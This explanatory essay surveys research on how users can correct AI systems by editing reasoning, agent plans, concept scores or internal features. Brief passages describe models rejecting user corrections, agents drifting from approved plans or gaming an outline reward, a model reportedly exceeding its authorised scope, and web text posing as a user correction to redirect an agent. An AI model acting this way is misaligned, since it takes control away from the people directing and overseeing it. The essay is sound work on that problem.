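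One edited text shows why. The edit changed the file alpha.log to unlocked but left in the conclusion that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent followed that conclusion. This is like changing 300 km to 400 km in the petrol example but leaving "30 litres" in the next sentence.

An editor for written reasoning should therefore have the model rewrite everything that depends on a changed step. Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test this, and as with the spreadsheet tool, the model may also change things the user wanted to keep. By default, the chat software for both models removes earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn, so a correction to the reasoning is lost unless the model's reply repeats it.

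### Steps that make little difference

The position of a step can affect how much it matters. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step, removed everything after it and measured how much less confident the model was in the right answer:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

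$LD$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one, adjusted so that different models are comparable. "Clean" is the original reasoning and "corrupt" is the version with the error. A result of 0 means the error made no difference, 100 means it erased the right answer's whole lead, and a negative result means it made the model more confident in the right answer.

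The effect was largest 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. Beyond that point, steps had little effect or a negative one. The models also differed greatly. On logic problems, the average was 84.3 for Llama-3.1-8B but −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, which still got 99% of the answers right. The researchers tested older models on 100 examples per task. They also cut the reasoning off at the error, so the models had no chance to notice it and recover.

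*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 more capable models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. Deleting a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer in only 0.1% of cases when it judged whether short reviews were positive or negative. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a deletion changed the answer in 74% to 88% of cases on five of six tasks.

The result for o4-mini looks suspicious. The researchers also gave it single sentences from its reasoning about a review, and it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. Many of its replies may have contained no usable answer, which would also inflate the figures for deleted sentences.

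A single sentence can also be unimportant in reasoning that is essential as a whole. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out steps, but deleting any one step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Later steps may repeat enough of the earlier ones to make up for the deletion. If a user corrects just one sentence, the others may override the correction.

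Reasoning may matter less when a model has already learned the answer. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the logic of the first step written by an agent based on GPT-4o. The final answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but only 20% of mathematics questions. The difference is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the paper describes an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning, too few to produce all these percentages.

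### Robust or correctable?

Developers want models to notice mistakes in their reasoning and recover from them, while users who correct a step want the correction to stay. But an inserted mistake and a user's correction can look the same in the text, because both are steps that don't fit what came before. Training a model to recover from inserted mistakes could therefore make it resist users' corrections.

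The conflict is weakest when the model can check the edit. In one example from von Recum and colleagues, a model responded to a correct step from another source with "Wait", checked it and then accepted it. The errors in their experiment were real, and the models could solve the problems, so the models were right to reject those errors and might still accept correct edits.

An edit is harder to judge when the user knows something the model doesn't, or wants something else. Suppose a model writes "the cheapest flight is best", and the user changes this to "the flight with the shortest layover is best". The model can't calculate which is right. If the original request mentioned saving money, a model might treat the edit as a mistake and go back to the cheapest flight. The robustness experiments didn't include such edits, so they don't show how often this would happen.

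### Telling the model who made the change

An obvious remedy is to label the edit as the user's instruction. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this by interrupting models' reasoning with new information that the models needed to answer correctly. For mathematics problems, the researchers first changed a value in the question, then supplied the correct value partway through. For programming problems, the updates added constraints, examples or new starting code.

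Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the information arrived late. When updates came 30% of the way through, the researchers attributed roughly 80% of the resulting errors to "self-doubt", meaning the model failed to confirm and use the new information. So models can reject true information from a user as well as false information from a tester.

The researchers then added a short note to the update, confirming that it came from the user. This solved the problem on two sets of easier mathematics questions. It narrowed the gap on competition mathematics and programming but didn't close it. Such notes therefore seem to help, but a user with a hard problem can't rely on them.

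These updates added to the task rather than changing a step the model had already written. A direct test would make the same edit to a step with and without a label, and compare how often the final answer follows the edit. It should include false edits, because a model that accepts anything with the right label has lost some of its protection against mistakes. The label must also be hard to fake. Otherwise a web page could include text labeled as the user's correction, and an agent that read the page might obey it.

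Even ending a model's reasoning section early doesn't always stop it from reasoning. When Wu and colleagues did this, models sometimes continued to reason in the answer, making it up to ten times as long.

### What happens when researchers count only correct answers

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the models had solved, and Ye and colleagues used only examples with correct answers. This makes it easier to attribute a later mistake to the edit. But Pan and Pan, in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (October 2026), object that leaving out wrong answers can bias estimates of faithfulness.

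Researchers gave models arithmetic problems with several linked calculations, then changed an intermediate value in each problem and checked whether the model's new answer was correct. GLM-5.3 passed this test on 50.7% of 1,000 problems, and on 58.1% of the 515 problems it had originally answered correctly.

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $A$ be 1 if the model responds correctly to the change and 0 if not. The score for correct answers alone is $E[AC]/E[C]$, where $E$ means the average over all problems, and the score for all answers is $E[A]$. The difference between them is

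$$\Delta = \frac{E[AC]}{E[C]} - E[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)$, is positive if the model tends to succeed at both on the same problems. GLM-5.3 succeeded at both on about 299 of the 1,000 problems, compared with about 261 expected if the two were unrelated. About 43% of this gap arose because problems with fewer calculations were easier in both respects. The rest is unexplained.

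Wrong answers matter most for user control because people usually edit reasoning when something has gone wrong. The figures for GLM-5.3 imply that it passed the test on only about 43% of the problems it had originally got wrong. A score based only on the problems it got right would have been too optimistic.

The size of the bias is less certain than the mathematics. All four models that made mistakes had a positive gap, but only two of the gaps were statistically significant on their own. Pan and Pan also changed the problem and had the model start again, instead of editing its reasoning. The formula would apply to edited reasoning too, but the gap could be larger, smaller or negative.

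### Interfaces for editing reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, an interface that shows a model's reasoning as a tree. For a question about where to go for spring break, one branch might cover beaches, with smaller branches for popular and quieter ones. Users can edit, add or delete parts of the tree, or have the model regenerate them. The model then writes its answer from the edited tree. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights the related parts of the reasoning.

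Hippo also stops to ask for information when the reasoning depends on something about the user. An early version stopped at every part of the tree, but this demanded too much of users' attention, so the researchers limited the questions to places where the model needs clarification or context.

The tree is closer to a surrogate process than raw reasoning is. Another model, GPT-4o, divides the text into topics, and users can collapse a branch into a summary. GPT-4o labels the original text instead of rewriting it, which may be wise given how paraphrasing affected accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' experiments.

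Sixteen people compared Hippo with a simpler interface that also let them edit the reasoning. They reported significantly more control with Hippo, and said they could make better sense of the reasoning and were more aware of its assumptions. They were also more confident in their final decisions. Since both interfaces allowed editing, these results are stronger evidence for the benefits of the tree and the questions than for those of editing itself.

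The participants' reports also can't show whether their edits worked as intended, since people can feel in control of settings that do nothing. The problem from the file-moving task could reappear when a Hippo user returns to a finished tree and changes an earlier part. If a user changes "prefers beaches" to "prefers mountains" without regenerating the branches below it, the answer could still recommend Cancun.

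## Can users steer an AI agent by editing its plan?

An agent's plan is usually shorter than its written reasoning, and each step names something the agent is supposed to do. A user who changes a step can check the agent's actions to see whether the change took effect.

Some agents write a plan before they act and then work from it. Other tools rebuild a list of steps from an agent's log after it has acted. The two lists can look the same on screen, but only the rebuilt one is derived separately from the agent's actual process. A plan the agent works from is part of that process, so editing it is direct control, like switching prompts in PromptPaint. Such a plan would count as a surrogate process only under Terry and colleagues' later, looser definition.

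### A plan that users edit before the agents act

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a planning tool for a team of four agents that handle code, mathematics, web searches and everyday reasoning. A language model splits the user's question into subtasks and assigns each to an agent. AMBIPOM draws the plan as a graph, with a box for each subtask and an arrow wherever one subtask needs another's result.

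One question asks for the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players, the NBA's Rookies of the Year for 1987 and 2005. A plan might identify both players, look up where each was born and calculate the distance. If $P$ is the current plan, the user can get a new plan $P'$ in three ways:

$$P' = \begin{cases} \text{planner}(P, c) & \text{comment } c \text{ on the whole plan} \\ \text{planner}(S, c) \oplus (P \setminus S) & \text{comment } c \text{ on a selected part } S \\ \text{apply}(P, e) & \text{direct edit } e \end{cases}$$

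"Planner" is the language model. When a user comments on the whole plan, the model rewrites all of it. When a user comments on a part, the model receives and rewrites only that part, and AMBIPOM joins the result ($\oplus$) to the rest of the plan ($P \setminus S$). A direct edit, such as deleting a box or redrawing an arrow, doesn't involve the model, so the plan changes exactly as the user specified. Users can also merge or split boxes, by hand or with the model's help.

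The researchers compared ways of repairing a plan by breaking each of a set of correct plans in a known way and giving the model a comment describing the repair. For 50 mathematics problems, they then ran the repaired plans and checked the final answers. They also had the model turn the comment into a list of direct edits.

| Repair needed | Rewrite whole plan | Rewrite selected part | Rewrite part, with whole plan visible | List of direct edits |
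|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Assign a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| All repairs | 84% | 55% | 66% | 55% |

Local repairs worked well when only the wording of a step was wrong, but often failed when the plan needed a different structure. This seems to be partly because the model couldn't see the rest of the plan. Letting it change the connections between the selected part and the rest made the results even worse, with 19% correct overall. The figures overstate how well lists of direct edits worked, because 53 of the 250 attempts contained an invalid edit and were left out. Counting those as failures would lower their overall share of correct results to about 44%.

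When the model rewrote the whole plan, it left a surprisingly high 97% to 100% of the other steps unchanged on average, depending on the type of repair. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only comments on the whole plan, not those on a part, identified boxes by number. The planner was also GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

### Did more ways of editing help?

He and colleagues also had 13 people from an industrial research lab repair plans for eight questions. For four of the questions, they used a basic version of AMBIPOM that let them comment on the whole plan and make simple direct edits. For the other four, they used the full version, which added comments on selected parts and tools for merging and splitting steps.

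People got the right final answer for 71.2% of questions with the basic version and 63.5% with the full one, a difference of four questions out of 52. They took just over eight minutes per question with either version, but carried out about 30 operations with the basic version and 45 with the full one. They found direct editing less effortful in the full version. The results give no sign that the extra tools improved accuracy, though the sample is too small to show that they reduced it.

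Both versions let people edit the plan, so the study can't show whether editing works better than asking again. It does suggest that checking is harder than editing. Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect the plan before running it, but later in their sessions they grew tired and began to accept plausible results without verifying them.

### A workflow rebuilt from the agent's log

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the agent's log. The agent takes a dataset and a request, such as predicting which customers will cancel a subscription, then cleans the data, trains a model and evaluates it. This produces a long log of reasoning, code, commands and error messages.

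The agent adds a marker to the log whenever it finishes a stage, and MUSE divides the log at these markers. A language model then describes each stage at five levels of detail: a title, a short summary, a list of smaller steps, the same list with files and settings, and the raw log. Users move between the levels with a slider. MUSE produces these descriptions while the agent is still working, so users can intervene before it finishes.

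In the paper's example, a sales manager wants to forecast demand from past sales. A warning appears on a stage the agent has just finished. The agent has deleted every row with a missing value, including each product's earliest sales, which lack the history needed to fill every column. The manager clicks "Revise", and MUSE offers three repairs. He chooses to keep rows with partial history. MUSE combines this choice with details of the stage and the warning into an instruction, which it sends to the agent.

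This fits the stricter definition of a surrogate process. The description is simpler than the log, a separate model derives it, and the user can act on it to change the agent's work. The user's changes go back to the agent through a language model, so this step has the same weakness as in the spreadsheet tool.

Fifteen people tested MUSE in three groups of five. Each person had up to 30 minutes for each of two tasks. One group saw the raw log, and another saw summaries and the same kind of warnings but had to find and fix the problem themselves. All three groups could write to the agent.

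| What people had | Successful tasks (of 10) | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 5 | 26 minutes |
| Summaries and warnings | 9 | 19 minutes |
| MUSE | 9 | 17 minutes |

Most of the improvement came with the summaries and warnings. Being able to revise a step in place added no successes, though the success rate was already nine out of ten, which left little room for more. The two minutes it saved could easily be chance (p = 0.875). It led people to resolve more warnings, 2.8 on average compared with 0.8. People who could revise steps also rated their confidence in their results highest, at 5.8 on average, compared with 4.2 and 2.6 in the other groups. Confidence is a poor guide to success here too, since the group with only summaries and warnings succeeded just as often.

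The five people using MUSE revised steps ten times in total, about once per task. More than half of all warnings concerned the agent's unchecked assumptions about the data, such as what a column contained. People mostly did not act on warnings that depended on interpreting the data, revising two steps and asking about one. They made seven revisions in response to warnings about method, such as testing a model on only one portion of the data. Chen, Tong and colleagues suggest that people act when a warning comes with an obvious fix. If so, users may be skipping the questions they could know more about than the agent.

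### Which steps must run again?

Suppose the agents answering the basketball question look up the 1987 player's birthplace, then the 2005 player's, then the distance. The user notices that the agents have the wrong 1987 player. The agents need the correct player's birthplace and a new distance, but they can keep the 2005 player's birthplace even though they looked it up after the mistake. An edit affects the results that depend on the changed step, which may be only some of the later results.

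*CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to finding patients for medical studies. In one example, a user asks for patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension and then adds that they must be under 40. The system stores the definition as $(p_1 \lor p_2) \land p_3$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two conditions and $p_3$ is the age limit. The searches for diabetes and hypertension are still valid, so the system only has to check ages and combine the results.

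The system can reuse a computation $v$ under the following rule:

$$\text{reuse}(v) = \text{same}(v) \land \text{available}(v) \land \bigwedge_{p \in \text{parents}(v)} \text{reuse}(p)$$

- $\text{same}(v)$ means that the edit hasn't changed what the computation does or its settings.
- $\text{available}(v)$ means that its saved result still exists.
- $\text{parents}(v)$ are the computations whose results it uses, all of which must be reusable as well.

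Three corrections to searches of real hospital records illustrate the rule. When the researchers added a lung disease to a search for patients with cirrhosis, CohortFlow kept the cirrhosis result. When they raised a potassium threshold from 5.5 to 6.0, it repeated the potassium search and every step that used its results. When they widened the permitted gap between high potassium and a procedure from 7 to 14 days, it kept the searches for both events and only compared their dates again.

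The rule is cautious, because the system could have filtered the old result instead of repeating the search. Every patient with potassium above 6.0 was already among those above 5.5. But for a medical study, it's better to do some unnecessary computation than to keep a result that is no longer valid.

The rule depends on a complete record of which computations use which results. This is feasible for database searches, but an agent working on an ordinary computer may read a file that an earlier step changed, even though no arrow in the plan connects the two steps. If a user edits the earlier step, the software could then keep an outdated result.

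### Editing a definition instead of a plan

CohortFlow's users change their definition of the patient group, and the system works out what to do. In Terry and colleagues' terms, this is specification alignment, not process alignment. It suits a doctor who knows exactly which patients she wants but not how the hospital organises its database.

A definition helps her less when the method is wrong. CohortFlow has to match "hypertension" to diagnosis codes to search the records. If it chose the wrong codes, the definition would still look correct, much like the SQLucid query for "French" citizens in a database that listed them under "France". She would need to see the step where the system chose the codes.

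Chen, Serapio and colleagues tested 126 corrections in 100 scenarios based on the entry criteria of clinical trials. They compared updating only the affected part of a definition with regenerating all of it. The two methods were about equally accurate, with F1 scores of 77.0% and 76.4%. After the system had finished a definition, a local update took 17 seconds on average, compared with 49 for full regeneration. While the system was still working, the times were 39 and 70 seconds. These times cover interpreting the correction, not searching patient records, so the three examples above are the only evidence about reusing search results.

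Local updates combined conditions correctly with "and" and "or" in 85.7% of 35 cases, compared with 94.3% for full restarts, though this difference could be due to chance. Of eight deliberately ambiguous corrections, the local method asked for clarification on one and the full restart on four. AMBIPOM's local repairs had a similar weakness because a change that made sense by itself might not fit the rest.

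Both the accuracy and the gap might differ with a better model, since the researchers used a small one with eight billion parameters. They also wrote the corrections themselves, with help from an AI system, and real corrections from doctors might be less clear.

### Actions the agent has already taken

Repeating a database search does no harm, but an agent that books flights or sends emails can't simply go back and try again.

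Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, address part of this problem. Plover's agent uses ordinary programs by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. Its plan at time $t$ is $P_t = (C_t, U_t)$, where $C_t$ contains the completed steps and $U_t$ the pending ones. Every revision must satisfy

$$C_{t+1} = C_t$$

so users can change only what the agent hasn't done yet. They can edit the pending steps, type a correction or mark the right spot on a screenshot. Plover then proposes a revised plan for them to approve.

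Leaving completed steps unedited keeps the record accurate but doesn't undo them. Suppose a flight-booking agent has charged the wrong card. Editing the completed payment step would only falsify the record. The user has to add a new step, such as requesting a refund, which the airline might refuse.

Other researchers have tried undoing actions an agent has already taken. Chen, Serapio and colleagues describe a method called Earliest-Conflict Rollback, which keeps the work done before the first action that conflicts with the user's change, and a system called Shepherd, which can reverse a run or start a new branch from an earlier point. Such methods can restore files and program states that the software controls, but they can't undo the sending of an email that someone has already read. The user needs a chance to edit the plan before the agent takes irreversible actions like this.

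Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 computer tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had previously failed. Without help, Plover's agent did not fully complete 26 of them. When the researchers reran those 26 with a person intervening, 17 succeeded completely, 6 succeeded partly and 3 failed. The person intervened about twice per task, for less than 30 seconds each time.

The paper's first author did the intervening, so this is an estimate of what an expert can achieve. The times also exclude watching the agent and noticing that something is wrong, which is probably more work for an ordinary user than the intervention itself. The researchers did not rerun the 26 tasks without help for comparison. Some might have succeeded anyway, since Plover's agent completed 12 of the original 38 on its first attempt.

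The timing of an edit mattered. Two of the three tasks that still failed had begun with a mistaken plan. The mistake had spread through later steps, so fixing one pending step at a time couldn't repair either task.

### Plans in everyday agents

Coding agents already have permission modes that range from only suggesting changes to acting without asking for approval. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) describes Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor's agent mode as variations on one pattern, in which requests, actions and results appear in a single stream of text.

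De Masi gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent for checks on a web form. The agent proposes to check the email format, check the password's strength and update the tests. The programmer chooses "edit", drops the password check and asks for a check that usernames are unique. The agent shows the revised list and waits for approval. De Masi argues for this design from general principles and doesn't test it on users.

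He and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot and Gemini Deep Research also let users review a plan and request changes through conversation. In research systems such as Cocoa and Magentic-UI, users can add, rewrite or remove steps directly. Chen, Tong and colleagues describe a data-analysis tool by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that also lets users edit the assumptions behind a plan.

A user can also reject a plan. In *PLANTAIN*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2025) trained a model to show a short plan before it continues reasoning. If the user rejects the plan, the model writes a different one. This gives the user less precise control than editing, but it wastes little work because the user discards only a plan and not a finished answer. The model's share of correct answers rose by about 6% across several mathematics and coding tests, and its first visible response came over 60% sooner. However,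 another language model judged the plans in place of a user, so the results don't show how well people would choose.

Approving a plan gives less control than approving an action. When a coding agent asks permission to change a file, it can show the exact lines the software will save. A plan only describes what the agent intends to do. But approving every action takes constant attention, and people who tire of checking may approve things they haven't read.

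### Does the agent keep to the plan?

An approved plan controls an agent only if the agent follows it. AMBIPOM partly enforces this. Its software sends each subtask to the agent named in the plan, so no agent can skip one. But an agent can still carry out a subtask wrongly. If a subtask is to find the tuition fees for local residents, the search agent could return the fees for everyone else, and the plan would look the same.

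In 12 of Plover's 26 unsuccessful runs, the agent gradually drifted away from the task. Venkatesan and colleagues trace only four of these to a planning mistake, so reading the plan in advance probably wouldn't have prevented the other eight.

Plans can also be incomplete. In a separate test, the researchers recorded 25 runs in ordinary programs, had a language model guess the task behind each one, and gave the guessed task to Plover. The agent could carry out 97% of the planned steps, but the plans covered only 62% of the phases in the recorded runs. Some of the mismatch may come from wrong guesses about the task. Still, a user who checks that each listed step is sensible could easily overlook a missing one.

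Training may not encourage a model to follow its own plan either. Liang and colleagues rewarded their model for using the right format, writing an outline that another model found helpful, producing code that passed tests, and including tests of its own. None of these rewards compared the code with the outline, so a model could earn the full reward by writing a good outline and then solving the problem another way. The paper's accuracy results don't show whether the model does this.

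Researchers could test directly whether editing a plan changes what an agent does by deleting one step from an approved plan, running the agent many times and counting how often it carries out the step anyway. They could also add a step and count how often the agent performs it, then compare both figures with runs of the original plan. The main evaluations of AMBIPOM, MUSE and Plover instead measured success, time and effort, and an agent can do well on all three even when it departs from its plan.

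In September 2026, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. For the most important steps, limiting what an agent can do is safer than relying on its plan. If the booking software had withheld the user's saved card, the agent couldn't have charged it under any plan.

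## Can a surrogate be read from a network's internals and used to change them?

A network that identifies a bird in a photograph doesn't write out a plan or its reasoning, so a user who wants to correct how it reached its answer needs names for what it computes along the way. Developers can make a new network compute named concepts, or they can look for such concepts inside an existing network.

### Networks that must use named concepts

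Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that predict a list of concepts and then work out the answer from that list alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\hat{c}$ contains a score for each concept, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. The second stage, $f$, takes only these scores as input. If someone changes a score and runs $f$ again, they get the answer the network would have given if it had predicted that score.

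In the bird task, the network chose among 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. As an example with invented numbers, suppose it has to tell two cuckoos apart in a badly lit photograph.

| | Network's prediction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black bill | 0.8 | 0 |
| Yellow bill | 0.2 | 1 |
| Long tail | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Black-billed cuckoo (2 × black bill + long tail) | 2.5 | 0.9 |
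| Yellow-billed cuckoo (2 × yellow bill + long tail) | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The network first classifies the bird as a black-billed cuckoo. A birdwatcher who can see that the bill is yellow corrects both bill scores, and the network's answer changes. Koh and colleagues also changed related attributes together, so one statement about wing colour set every wing-colour attribute.

Like the plan an agent works from, the list of concepts is part of the actual process and not a surrogate for it.

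Another network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two of the concepts reduced its typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird network needed corrections to several groups of attributes before it improved much, partly because the researchers picked the groups at random.

A program, rather than a person, made these corrections by looking up the right values, and for birds it used the typical attributes of the species. Each correction therefore also revealed something about the right answer. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike.

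Forcing the network to use concepts had little effect on its accuracy. The best concept network got 19.9% of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and did slightly better than the ordinary network on the knee X-rays. But someone has to label the concepts in the training data, and the list of concepts may leave out something important. Developers could make up for missing concepts by adding a direct connection from the photograph to the answer. Koh and colleagues warn that this connection might also carry information about a concept on the list, such as the colour of the bill. Correcting the bill scores would then change only part of the information the network uses about the bill.

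### When a score carries more than its name

A network can use a concept's numerical score to store information that has nothing to do with the concept's name, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network learns to score "black bill" at about 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for ravens, although both birds have black bills. Its second stage can then use that score to tell the two species apart. If the network scores a raven's bill at 0.3 by mistake and a user correctly changes this to 1, the second stage may wrongly answer "crow".

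Koh and colleagues trained one knee network with much more weight on predicting the final grade than on predicting the concepts. Correcting its concept scores to the true values slightly increased its error. Leakage would explain this, but the scores may also just have matched the concepts badly.

One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which leaves little room for extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that these networks started out much less accurate and improved slowly when a user corrected only a few concepts. The paper's method keeps graded scores but penalises the network for storing extra information in them. Its average accuracy on birds then rose with each additional group of corrected concepts, though some individual corrections may still have made an answer worse.

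The effect of corrections also depends on how the network was trained. Koh and colleagues got the best results from a fully corrected knee network when they had trained its second stage on true concept values. Without corrections, that network did slightly worse than networks trained in other ways, because its second stage had to work with imperfect predictions, which it had never seen in training. A developer choosing a training method therefore has to decide whether people will correct the network.

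### Correcting a concept in an existing network

Most networks have no list of concepts, but a simple model called a probe can sometimes predict concepts from their activations. When Koh and colleagues tried this on an ordinary network for identifying birds, the probes got 9% of attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the networks built around concepts. It was also unclear how to edit the activations to change only the chosen concept.

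Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a way to do this. They train a probe on a small set of examples with labelled concepts. When a user corrects a concept, their software looks for a new internal state that satisfies the probe and stays as close as possible to the old one:

$$\arg\min_{z'}\ \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^c\bigl(q(z'), c'\bigr) + d(z, z')$$

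- $z$ is the original list of activations in one layer, and $z'$ is the edited list.
- $q$ is the probe, and $c'$ contains the concept values that the user wants.
- $\mathcal{L}^c$ measures how far the probe's reading is from those values.
- $d$ is the distance between the old and new activations.
- $\lambda$ sets how much satisfying the probe matters compared with staying close.

The later layers then calculate a new answer from $z'$. Unlike the list in a concept bottleneck model, the probe's readings meet all three conditions for a surrogate process.

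A small invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose a layer has two activations, both 0.2, and the probe adds them to judge whether an X-ray shows fluid in the lungs. It reads 0.4, and a doctor corrects this to 1. The smallest change that satisfies the probe raises both activations to 0.5. If the later layers use the sum, the network's answer can change. But if they use only the difference between the two activations, which is zero before and after the edit, the answer stays the same because the network never uses the concept that the probe reads.

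Something like this may have happened with real chest X-rays. Networks trained in the usual way did not respond usefully when findings such as fluid or fractures were corrected. Laguna and colleagues suggest these networks may not have relied strongly on the findings. Corrections did help networks trained in the usual way identify animals from 85 attributes, though that task was easy and all the methods did well.

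The researchers then retrained the later layers so that corrected states would lead to better answers. They kept the earlier layers fixed, so the probe still worked. The retrained X-ray networks responded to corrections better than networks built around concepts from the start. Without corrections, the retrained network correctly ranked pairs of X-rays, one with a finding and one without, about 81% of the time, compared with 79% before retraining and 77% for the concept network.

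This retraining makes the system fit the surrogate. It gives the doctor a working control, but it doesn't show that the original network used these findings.

The method needs few labels. In an artificial task, corrections still had a clear effect when the researchers used only 0.5% of the original labels. The method also worked on everyday photographs when another AI model labelled the concepts. An alternative, which inserts a new layer of concepts into an existing network and bases the answer on them, did less well. When its list of concepts was incomplete, correcting the concepts made its answers worse. The researchers think leakage may be the cause.

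As in the bird study, the corrections came from the datasets. The X-ray task was also unusually favourable because the network only had to decide whether there was any finding, so a doctor who had corrected every individual finding would have little need for the network's answer.

### Replacing part of a language model

A fixed list of concepts works better for models that assess images of birds or X-rays than for language models, which may use millions of concepts that nobody has listed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a training process to find these concepts. They built a more readable stand-in for part of a model and used it to diagram the steps behind a single answer.

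Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs to reproduce their outputs while using few features at once. Features are the units that make up the substitute, and they often correspond to something a person can recognise. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

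The replacement model is the original model with this substitute in place. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so easy cases didn't raise this figure.

To study one prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns fixed and add error terms that make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the original output, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence of faithfulness. The researchers draw the active features as a graph, with arrows showing how much each one contributes to the next. The error terms also appear in the graph, but nothing explains where they come from.

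For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed two main kinds of computation in parallel. Some features computed the last digit of the answer, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Others estimated the total at around 92. Together they produced 95.

The researchers tested this by reversing the activations of features in the original model. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph suggested. The 8 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore predicted which digit would change but not its new value.

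Broader tests gave similar results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated well with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match). But when the researchers made the same change in the replacement and in the original, the results diverged over later layers, so someone editing an early feature would have trouble predicting the effect on the answer.

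### What the graphs leave out

The Anthropic team estimates that its graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it has tried. One reason for the failures is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. When a model had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because option B was correct. The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. In the graph for a disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

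The features also don't divide the model's work the way a user would. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Someone who wanted to stop the model from using that word would have to find several features, each covering some of the contexts. The researchers therefore group similar features by hand.

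Labels can also be wrong. The team first thought that one feature stood for any sum ending in 5, but it responded only to a 6 plus a 9. A user who trusted the first label and switched the feature off would have wrongly expected the model to fail at 2 + 3. The researchers caught this mistake because they could check every two-digit sum, but nobody can list every situation in which a model might refuse a request.

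A graph can contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows even after researchers remove the less important ones. It is simpler than the model but far too complicated for a user who just wants a better answer.

### Reading and swapping unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a method whose output is much easier to read. For any point in a model's computation, it produces a ranked list of words that the model's internal state would tend to make it say, now or later. The researchers call it the Jacobian lens:

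$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

- $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$.
- The fraction measures how a small change to that state affects the final layer, at the same token or a later one, $t'$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions in 1,000 texts, which leaves out effects that are peculiar to one text.
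- $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning a final state into a score for every token it knows.
- "Norm" rescales the result, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens showed the word "spider" in the middle layers, although "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

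To test whether the model was using the word "spider", they swapped it for "ant". Each word has a direction in the model's internal state. If the state has a strength of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", the swap exchanges the two numbers and changes nothing else. After the swap, the model answered 6.

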